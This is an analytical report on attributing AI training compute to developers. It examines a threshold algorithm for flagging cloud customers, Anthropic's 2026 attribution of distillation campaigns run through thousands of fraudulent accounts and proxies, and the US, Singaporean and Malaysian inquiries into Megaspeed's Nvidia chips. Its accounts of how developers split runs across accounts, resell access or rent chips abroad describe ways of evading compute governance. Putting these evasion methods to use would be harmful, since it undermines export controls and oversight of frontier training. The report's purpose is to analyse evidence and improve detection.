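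5. Mark the customer "to-be-inspected" if any of these totals reaches the legal limit, or if the total divided by the time taken reaches the speed threshold.

Suppose a customer trains a model for 50 days using 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then continues training it as a new job using another 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither job reaches 10<sup>26</sup>, but the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the algorithm marks the customer for inspection. It would also mark a laboratory that trained four unrelated models in a row, each with 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because it does not check whether a model passed from one job to the next. Adding this check would remove some false alarms. Providers could look for the transfer in the data they already measure entering and leaving a cluster, because a saved copy of a large model is a large file.

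The algorithm's stated input is a list of jobs that are running or scheduled. To add up a sequence of jobs, a provider would also have to keep records of finished ones, perhaps for several years. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identity records, but not a history of every job.

Adding up sequential jobs can push a customer over the limit on total operations, but it doesn't affect the result of the speed test. The speed of a sequence is an average of its jobs' speeds, so it can reach the threshold only if at least one job reaches it alone. The speeds of simultaneous jobs add up, so for these the algorithm does require evidence of a connection. Chips that train one model together have to exchange large updates to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at regular intervals.

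Seferis and Fist set the threshold for exchanged data by multiplying the size of the model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, and a run with 100,000 updates:

10<sup>12</sup> × 2 bytes × 100,000 = 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes, or 200,000 terabytes

Dividing this by 1,000 gives 200 terabytes, or about 23 megabytes a second over 100 days. Two unrelated jobs could easily exchange that much if they drew on the same store of data. A low threshold makes the algorithm less likely to miss a divided run, but it also makes the exchange weaker evidence of one.

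### A speed threshold of about 1,070 chips

Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so that a customer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. Three years is about 94.6 million seconds, so for a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 94,600,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format widely used in training. The threshold therefore equals the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s, or about 800 if the target is four years. If the provider measured actual speed instead, and the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, a customer would need about 2,700 chips to reach the three-year threshold.

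Many lawful customers would use more than 1,070 chips, which is less than 2 per cent of the 60,000 needed for a 90-day run at the legal limit. A company serving a popular chatbot could need more, as could a laboratory training models far below the limit. A laboratory using 2,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, for example, would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 2 per cent of the limit. Classification software would not help this laboratory, because it would in fact be training a model.

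The algorithm also sets no minimum duration. A customer that rented 1,100 H100s for one day could perform at most 9.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the limit, and the algorithm would still mark it for inspection. Marking only customers that sustain the speed for several weeks would remove many of these cases, but it would also delay detection.

Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year, so they want experts to review the thresholds regularly. If a government cut the limit by two thirds to keep pace, the speed threshold would fall to about 360 H100s. Each such cut would bring in more customers who had nothing to do with frontier training.

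Seferis and Fist prefer some unnecessary inspections to missing a dangerous run. They assume that false alarms do little harm because few providers and companies can afford frontier training. (They call a false alarm a "false negative", but the usual term is "false positive".) The assumption does not fit their own threshold, because surely more companies can rent 1,070 chips than can afford a frontier run. The rarer restricted runs are, the larger the share of inspections that fall on innocent companies. In the 2024 paper, Fist, Heim and others doubted whether even a 5 per cent error rate was acceptable.

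How much a false alarm burdens a customer depends on what the inspection involves, which Seferis and Fist do not specify. If an inspector only asks for a project description, the customer loses a few hours. If the inspector reads code and training data, the customer may have to reveal trade secrets or break a promise to its own clients. Seferis and Fist also do not say what a customer would have to prove to clear itself, or what would happen to its job in the meantime. A "to-be-inspected" label supports reasonable suspicion at most.

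### Accounts under different names

The algorithm starts from one customer's identity, so it can add up separate accounts only if somebody has already established that they belong to that customer. Seferis and Fist assume that KYC checks establish this. The algorithm would add up three accounts that Orlan opened in its own name. But in the Orlan example, the accounts are in the names of a subsidiary, a reseller and a software company, so the algorithm would treat them as three customers.

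The algorithm would still mark each of Accounts 1, 2 and 3 for inspection without using any information about the others. At a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip, they run at about 11, 9 and 8 times the speed threshold. This is an advantage of the speed test. When a developer divides a run into a sequence of jobs, each job still runs at full speed, even if it has a different name on the contract. But there would be three separate inspections, and the one of Account 3 might concern a customer-service chatbot.

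To connect Accounts 1 and 2, the provider would need to record both as Orlan's. It could use ownership records to do this for the subsidiary, but for Account 2 it would need Pell's client list. With both accounts under one identity, the algorithm would find the heavy traffic between them and add up their operations. The total would be 0.76 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 40 per cent utilisation, which is below the limit, and 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> at peak speed, which is above it. The labelling step uses the theoretical peak speed, so a provider that also used it here would conclude that the accounts had exceeded the limit even though the measured computing had not.

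Within one data centre, the provider could look for linked accounts first and then ask who was behind them. Heim and colleagues note that network records can show the source, destination and timing of traffic between nodes. The provider could search these records for accounts that exchange data the way parts of one training run do, even if the contracts are in different names. This would connect Accounts 1 and 2 without Pell's help. It would not prove that Orlan controlled both, since two companies can work on a joint project, but it would give the investigator a good reason to demand Pell's client list.

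Joining accounts is harder when they are with different providers. Each provider can see that data left its data centre and where it went next, but not what the machines at the other end were doing. Ansari notes that providers' records cover only their own machines, so somebody would have to combine the records. Seferis and Fist propose reports to a central body that use codes instead of customers' legal names to protect privacy. A code would connect two accounts only if both providers assigned it to the same customer. A subsidiary at one provider and a reseller at another would probably receive different codes, unless the codes also covered beneficial owners and resellers' clients.

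The central body could compare traffic between accounts as well as codes. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods could let developers train frontier models on hardware spread over many locations. A lack of heavy traffic between two accounts is therefore becoming weaker evidence that they were working on different runs.

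## Anthropic's attribution of account networks to AI developers

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI model Claude, publicly attributed the activity of thousands of accounts to three Chinese AI developers. The accounts bought answers from Claude rather than renting chips, and Anthropic did not connect them to any particular chips. But the company faced much the same problem as an investigator looking at the three accounts in the Orlan example, and it used some of the same evidence, such as network addresses, payments and timing.

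Anthropic accused the three developers of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distil Claude without permission. It also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the three developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign to a developer "with high confidence", but gave no probability.

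| Developer | Exchanges | Main evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic did not divide the 24,000 accounts among the developers, except to say that Moonshot used hundreds.

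### Grouping the accounts

The equivalent of the chips link is easy to establish here because Anthropic's logs record which account sent each request. The control link is harder because Anthropic had to show that the accounts belonged to the same network, and then that a particular developer controlled them.

Payments and timing mostly help show which accounts belong together. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which Anthropic interpreted as one operator spreading its work across many accounts. That seems right, but the operator need not have been DeepSeek. Proxy services open accounts in bulk and resell access to Claude. One might pay for many accounts with the same card and spread any client's requests among them. As evidence against Orlan, Pell's payment of the invoices for Account 3 has the same weakness.

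A payment record can also lead to a victim of theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a follow-up published in September, reports that proxy services use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use its account. Requests made through a legitimate company's account may therefore come from someone else.

Network addresses can mislead, because everyone who uses the same proxy appears to be in the same place. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Shared addresses might correctly link these accounts to one network, but attributing the whole network to a developer would also implicate the unrelated customers. Addresses can also hide a user's country. In September, Anthropic attributed the use of a network of 5,380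 accounts to Moonshot, and most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Anthropic also relied on "infrastructure indicators", which it did not define. The term usually covers traces such as servers or software settings that an operator reuses. Unrelated operators can leave the same traces if they rent from the same hosting company or install the same free software, so a shared trace is stronger evidence when it is unusual.

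### Naming the developer

The best evidence for naming a developer was request metadata, the information sent with a request other than its text. Anthropic said it used this metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An unconnected proxy service would have little apparent reason to attach those people's details to its traffic.

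Even so, a researcher's details in the metadata do not prove that the employer directed the work, because an employee might use Claude for a private project or against the company's instructions. That is hard to believe for Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges if most of them carried such metadata. It is easier to believe for DeepSeek if only a few accounts carried it and Anthropic linked the rest to them by shared payment methods or request timing. Anthropic did not say how much its attribution depended on those links.

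Information in a request can also identify the wrong party. In the September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, and it counted almost 300,000 from Moonshot in ten days. One customer was an engineer who was building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company and thought the requests were going to Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests contained internal code and working passwords from several companies. An investigator relying only on those details could have concluded that one of these companies was behind the account.

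### What the requests were for

The workload link requires evidence that the buyer trained a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic pointed to huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a few skills, such as coding, that are especially useful for training. One typical prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless on its own, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Other prompts were requests to grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as scores in reinforcement learning.

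Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. A company might run one prompt over thousands of its own spreadsheets, or use Claude to grade its customer-service chatbot. Academics also distil commercial models for research, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee, and people in the field largely regard this as legitimate. These customers would not ordinarily need hundreds of accounts, although a proxy service might spread their requests across that many.

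The timing of the MiniMax campaign is also evidence about what the accounts were used for. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the dates with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits a developer that wants training data from the best model available, but many ordinary customers also switch quickly, and a reseller's traffic would move with them. Anthropic did not publish how much traffic other large customers moved that day, so readers cannot judge how unusual the switch was.

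A company that sells access to an AI model does not normally see what customers do with the model's answers. SenseTime, one of seven Chinese developers in the September report, was an exception. According to Anthropic, it used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. This is much more direct evidence of training than repetitive prompts are.

But SenseTime had also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A developer that does this benefits from accounts it never controlled. A law that punished whoever controlled the accounts would miss this developer, while one that punished whoever benefited would have to specify how much the developer needed to know about where the data came from.

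### Networks that serve several developers

The September report covers much more traffic, about 190 million exchanges across the five developers for which it gives totals. It also shows that different developers' work can end up in the same accounts. Anthropic said that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses.

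Attributing individual requests in networks like these is more accurate than attributing whole accounts. Rented chips are easier to attribute, since a large training run normally occupies its chips for weeks. But a reseller can rent the same chips to Orlan in March and to a university in April, so an authority would have to attribute the use of particular chips on particular dates.

Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The published evidence is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax had set up the service to collect conversations. That explains why MiniMax might want such a service, but not how Anthropic linked the service to MiniMax. An independent reseller in China might well offer the same selection, because its customers can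 already get Chinese models directly.

### Corroboration from other companies and the US government

Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it did not name the partners or the cases. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee. OpenAI later linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

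In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Caixin Global (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). By the end of that month, Anthropic had accused all of them except StepFun. It also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not.

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the accusers had worked independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, and it has agreed to exchange information on distillation with OpenAI and Google, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. If Anthropic wrongly linked an address to DeepSeek and passed it on, another company could find the address in its own logs and appear to confirm the link.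 The three agencies may have had their own intelligence, but a reader cannot tell how much of their finding came from the companies.

### Replies from the accused

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Moonshot later denied that distillation had improved its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design, VOA reports. That is a narrower claim than saying it never controlled the accounts. China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but in the same statement it called distillation widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

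Other critics have mostly attacked Anthropic's motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. Some people also find Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because music publishers are suing it for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, though any hypocrisy has no bearing on who controlled the accounts.

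Detailed denials would be difficult anyway, because DeepSeek cannot show that a researcher had left the company or was working on something else unless it knows which researcher Anthropic means. Anthropic said it was publishing the February post "to make the evidence available", but the post describes the evidence without including the addresses, metadata or payment records. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold these, including customers' privacy and the risk of teaching future offenders what to avoid. The September report lists domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, but has no such list for the distillation campaigns.

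The totals are also hard to check. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives 151 million exchanges between May and July, with nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool and no account total for the second. Both sets of numbers could be right because the periods differ, but nobody outside Anthropic can reconcile them.

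### Why it is easier to close an account than to prove a case

Anthropic can close an account without knowing which developer is behind it. An account that uses a false identity or resells access to China breaks Anthropic's rules whether the requests come from MiniMax or from a student in Shanghai. The decision to close an account is much safer than the attribution, because an error about the developer wouldn't make the closure wrong.

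Anthropic also gives some suspected customers a chance to respond. When its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the account holder to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans those who fail. This works like a small rebuttable presumption. A real customer in a permitted country can probably rebut it in a few minutes with a passport scan, but one who is unable or unwilling to provide a scan may be banned.

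A legal finding against DeepSeek would require proof that Anthropic does not need to close an account. A court would expect to see the logs, hear from someone who could explain them, and let DeepSeek challenge both. If the metadata is as Anthropic describes it, the evidence that Moonshot controlled the accounts linked to it would probably meet the balance of probabilities. Without the developer's own training records, it is harder to prove that a particular model learned from Claude's answers. Fox News quotes an Anthropic representative who was confident that the three developers had distilled Claude "at scale", but the company could not say precisely how much their models had improved.

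Distillation itself is not illegal, as Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) points out, so a legal case would have to rest on other grounds, such as fraud, breach of contract or theft of intellectual property.

A court would also consider that Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic supports export controls on AI chips and used the February findings to argue for them, on the grounds that distillation at scale "requires access to advanced chips". Training on the answers does require chips, but the account evidence does not show which chips the developers used or how they got them. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers responsible. These interests do not make the logs false, but they give Anthropic more reason to publish its successes than its mistakes. Anthropic did not disclose in either report how many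 accounts it banned in error or how many campaigns it could not attribute.

The accusations may have legal consequences even without a trial. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not added any company to the list for distillation by mid-October.

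## Investigations of rented chips in Southeast Asia and the United States

Anthropic started with accounts and never connected them to particular chips. By contrast, people investigating Chinese companies' access to Nvidia hardware usually find out who bought the chips, and sometimes where the chips are, but not who used them or what for. The largest such inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. The White House has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia servers in Thailand, and Reuters found that Shenzhen University had paid for access to Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. No court has found that any of the three broke US export law.

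### Diversion, buying for someone else, and rental

According to the White House, the servers that Moonshot allegedly used were in Thailand. But MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026) describes the alleged access as deliberate evasion, because the United States forbids exports of the same chips to China. News reports tend to treat all such cases as ways around the US chip ban.

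Diversion means sending goods on to a place or party that the export rules forbid, such as moving a server from Thailand to Shanghai without a US licence. If the server stays in Thailand and an engineer in Shanghai logs in to it, that is rental, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* calls a loophole. US law did not generally forbid such rental until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

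In 2023 the United States introduced rules against shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. A Malaysian data centre might therefore be acting illegally if it bought chips for a Chinese company, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

| Conduct | US law before November 2026 | What an investigator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sending restricted chips on to China | Illegal without a licence | Particular chips reached China |
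| Buying them abroad for a Chinese company | Potentially illegal | The buyer was acting for that company |
| Renting out chips in a data centre abroad | Generally lawful, even to Chinese customers | Some other prohibition applied |

The last two are hard to tell apart because a customer that pays for years of computing in advance can look much like an owner.

### The US inquiry into Megaspeed

Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and soon began buying chips in large quantities. According to business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million.

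In 2024 the US Commerce Department opened an inquiry after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, published on 17 November, describes the later steps (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

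The statement announces no charges. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that it also omits which regulations Megaspeed may have broken, which chips were involved and why Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Without that reason, readers can easily take Nvidia's decision for a finding of guilt. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* reports that Nvidia had identified Megaspeed as high-risk. Yet Nvidia was still publicly defending Megaspeed's ownership four months after it stopped selling to the company.

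The words "direct or indirect" were important in the request for records because many of Nvidia's chips go first to companies that build servers, so its own customer list would not include buyers further down the chain. The New York Times investigated Megaspeed in October 2025, using shipping records, company registers, photographs, site visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews. According to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*, a Taiwanese summary, trade data showed that most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company. The United States had already sanctioned that company for supplying technology to China's military.

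Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed continued to buy chips after June 2025. He asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, as RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports. The joint statement does not address this. If the list contained only the parent's name, a subsidiary could perhaps have kept ordering from a server maker that checked only names.

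### What the shipments and inspections prove

Several totals have appeared in the press, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Purchases of Nvidia chips by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, as of October 2025 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Imports of Nvidia hardware by Megaspeed and its affiliates, from 2023 to November 2025 |
| About $4.2 billion | Advance payments by an Alibaba subsidiary to Megaspeed and other companies |
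| About $13.3 billion | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in Megaspeed's records for 2024 and 2025 |

The import figure is the best guide to how much hardware Megaspeed had. The $13.3 billion total is the least reliable because it could count the same purchase more than once, by including a deposit, the order it secures and the loan that helps pay for that order.

Import records show that hardware entered a country on a certain date under a certain company's name, but not whether it was later diverted to another country. A US official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 to check. Three people familiar with inspections told the New York Times that officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment there still in its original boxes, according to an Arabic account, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. The officials feared that somebody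 would ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. They also suspected that some chips had already reached China, but had no conclusive evidence.

Boxed servers are a reasonable cause for suspicion, but they can also mean that the hardware arrived before the electricity or cooling was ready. An inspector could check by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later. Finding the same machines running would remove most of the suspicion, while Megaspeed would have to explain where any missing ones went. Nobody has published serial numbers from the 2024 visit or the June 2025 inspection, so outsiders do not know whether the US government has this evidence.

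A perfect count of the chips in a data centre would show whether any had been diverted, but it would not identify the customers using them. The New York Times reported that the Malaysian and Indonesian sites seemed to be serving customers in China remotely, and acknowledged that this was not necessarily illegal.

### Contracts with an Alibaba subsidiary

The most detailed evidence about Megaspeed's customers became public on 1 December 2026, when Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops AI models and sells cloud computing. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes two of the entries, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems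 using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, which suggests that the systems were rented.

The order and the deposit both work out at about $3.45 million a system, so Apex seems to have paid roughly the full price of the hardware up front. Apex may have been the real buyer, with Megaspeed holding the chips for it. Or Megaspeed, which had assets of only $33 million in 2023, may not have been able to afford the hardware unless a customer paid first. The agreements covered capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), and a customer that wants several years of scarce chips may well agree to finance them.

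To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the terms that the published figures leave out: who could sell the servers, who bore the loss if they broke or became obsolete, and whether Megaspeed could rent them to someone else when Apex was not using them. If Apex had all the rights and risks of an owner, there would be a strong case that the servers were bought on Alibaba's behalf.

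The contracts show that Apex, a company owned by Alibaba, paid for a very large amount of computing, like the subsidiary behind Account 1 in the Orlan example. They do not show that Alibaba's own engineers used it. Alibaba sells computing to other companies, so Apex might have been another reseller in the chain. The records also include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries, which contain no information about outside customers.

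The workload is even less certain. Khaleej Times reports that Megaspeed advertised Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack containing 72 Blackwell chips, and the price in the Apex order would fit such a rack. If the 440 systems were these racks, they contained 31,680 chips. With each chip running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 37 days, but they could equally have served Alibaba's chatbot to the public.

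Reuters acknowledged that the documents do not show who the end users were, whether Chinese companies logged in remotely or whether any hardware reached China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited other reporting, which claimed that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Even if that is true, someone would still have to show that the training took place on Megaspeed's machines.

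### A serial number in Shanghai

The best public evidence of banned chips in China comes from loan documents. Two Chinese companies offered or described Nvidia servers as collateral for loans, and according to their filings, the servers were at a data centre in Shanghai. One filing included a rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack and that its model matched Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Exporting such a rack to China has always required a US licence.

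A serial number is much better evidence than a shipping total because it identifies one machine, but the borrower must have given the lender the true number and location. A dishonest borrower could copy the number from a rack in another country, and the database would return the same result. An inspection by the lender would reduce that doubt, but Bloomberg's account does not mention one.

The trace also shows where the rack started and where it ended up, but not who had it in between. Bloomberg asked Gigabyte who had originally bought the rack and when, and Gigabyte declined to answer. A government could compel an answer from a company within its jurisdiction, then follow the rack from buyer to buyer. Until that happens, the rack could be evidence of either diversion by an unknown party or a licensed export that nobody has disclosed.

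The Shanghai site has ties to Alice Huang, and headlines have connected the rack to Megaspeed. But Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware there, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) repeats that caveat. Treating the rack as proof that Megaspeed diverted hardware would be the same mistake as blaming one developer for all the activity from a shared network address.

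Reuters found more equipment through a credit registry run by China's central bank. Companies linked to Huang's family and associates had raised finance on up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, and much of this equipment was listed at the same Shanghai site. HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes that these filings do not establish whether the servers contained banned chips, or how and when they entered China. The filings make it more plausible that Huang's associates had a use for diverted servers, but they do not link any server in Shanghai to one that Megaspeed imported.

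### Who controlled Megaspeed

Nvidia told the New York Times that its compliance team had checked Megaspeed and found it fully owned and operated by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. The public register supports the claim about ownership. It lists Swiftdata, a Singapore company, as Megaspeed's sole owner, and two Singaporeans as the only officers of both companies.

The register is less useful for identifying who was in charge. According to Khaleej Times, Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, after eight months. But the US government says she was chief executive when its agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left in August 2025. The entries may all have been correct, since a chief executive need not be a director, but someone relying on them would have missed Huang, the person investigators most wanted to question.

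Megaspeed shows other signs of Chinese influence. It separated from 7Road, a Chinese games company whose shareholders include China's central government and several local governments, and its current director reportedly lives in Shanghai. None of this is unusual for a business with Chinese origins. Apex's deposits seem more significant, because a customer that provides most of a company's money can have a great deal of influence without owning shares.

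### The Singaporean and Malaysian inquiries

Singapore and Malaysia are investigating Megaspeed under their own laws, so they and the US government have to prove different things. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its police are looking into suspected breaches of domestic law, which could include lying to a supplier.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained in November that the inquiry was harder because the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia went directly to other countries and never entered Singapore. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* reports that he also said Singapore had not received all the information it had requested from the United States. Investigators were still trying to locate the end users and verify documents. According to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, Wong said Singapore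 had questioned Huang but released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution". Her release does not settle whether anyone broke US law.

Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any AI chips imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, have left the country. Speedmatrix rents space in data centres and can import AI chips without a permit. Since July 2025, however, anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit, and the ministry says it has never granted one to Speedmatrix.

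If Malaysian customs can show that Speedmatrix has sent chips abroad since July 2025, it will not need to prove who used them or for what. Officials could compare the serial numbers of imported servers with those still in the data centres. An earlier shipment would be harder to punish in Malaysia unless someone gave customs false information, but it could still have broken US law.

### The blacklisting of 23 November

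On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not claim in the rule that any diversion had occurred. The department could list the companies based on suspicion about their future conduct and did not have to hear from them first.

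The seven companies now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and officials will refuse it by default. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of them, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. A company listed by mistake could therefore lose its supply of American hardware and the data centre space it rents for the hardware it already has.

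The list may give the wrong country for one company. It places three of the companies in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry recognises only two of them as Malaysian. The third is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company. The error, if it is one, is a little surprising in a case that began two years earlier, but it probably makes little practical difference because the licence requirement applies to the named company.

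Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous". It says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions, and it promises to use all legal means to protect its rights. This denial does not rule out that Apex rented a great deal of computing from Megaspeed, which would not have required diverting any chips.

The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. In November it hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal inquiry and dismissed the press allegations as lacking verifiable evidence, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. That objection is fair for the claim that Megaspeed itself sent chips to China, since nobody has published proof of it, but not for the claim that Megaspeed sold computing to a Chinese-owned company. When the department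 blacklisted Megaspeed, the criminal inquiry was still open and prosecutors had not charged the company.

### Moonshot's alleged servers in Thailand

The accusation against Moonshot began on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had accessed others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

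Acquiring the servers could well have been illegal, because someone either sent them to China without a licence or bought them for a Chinese company. But using someone else's servers in Thailand was generally lawful at the time. Nvidia seems to have accepted that such rental took place, since it reportedly told data-centre clients to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of capacity.

Kratsios disclosed very little that anyone could check. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, which carries the AFP report of his post, does not give the number of servers, the operator, the data centre, the contract or any dates. The government may have had invoices, intercepted messages or an informant, and may have had good reasons for keeping them secret. Without them, the only public evidence for the chips and control links is Kratsios's statement. For the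 workload link, he claimed only that training was likely.

Moonshot might have wanted foreign servers to run its finished models rather than to train new ones. Tom's Hardware, citing CNBC, reports that Moonshot was negotiating to lease clusters of at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly to run finished models. Moonshot also asked about capacity for training, so its plans are consistent with either purpose.

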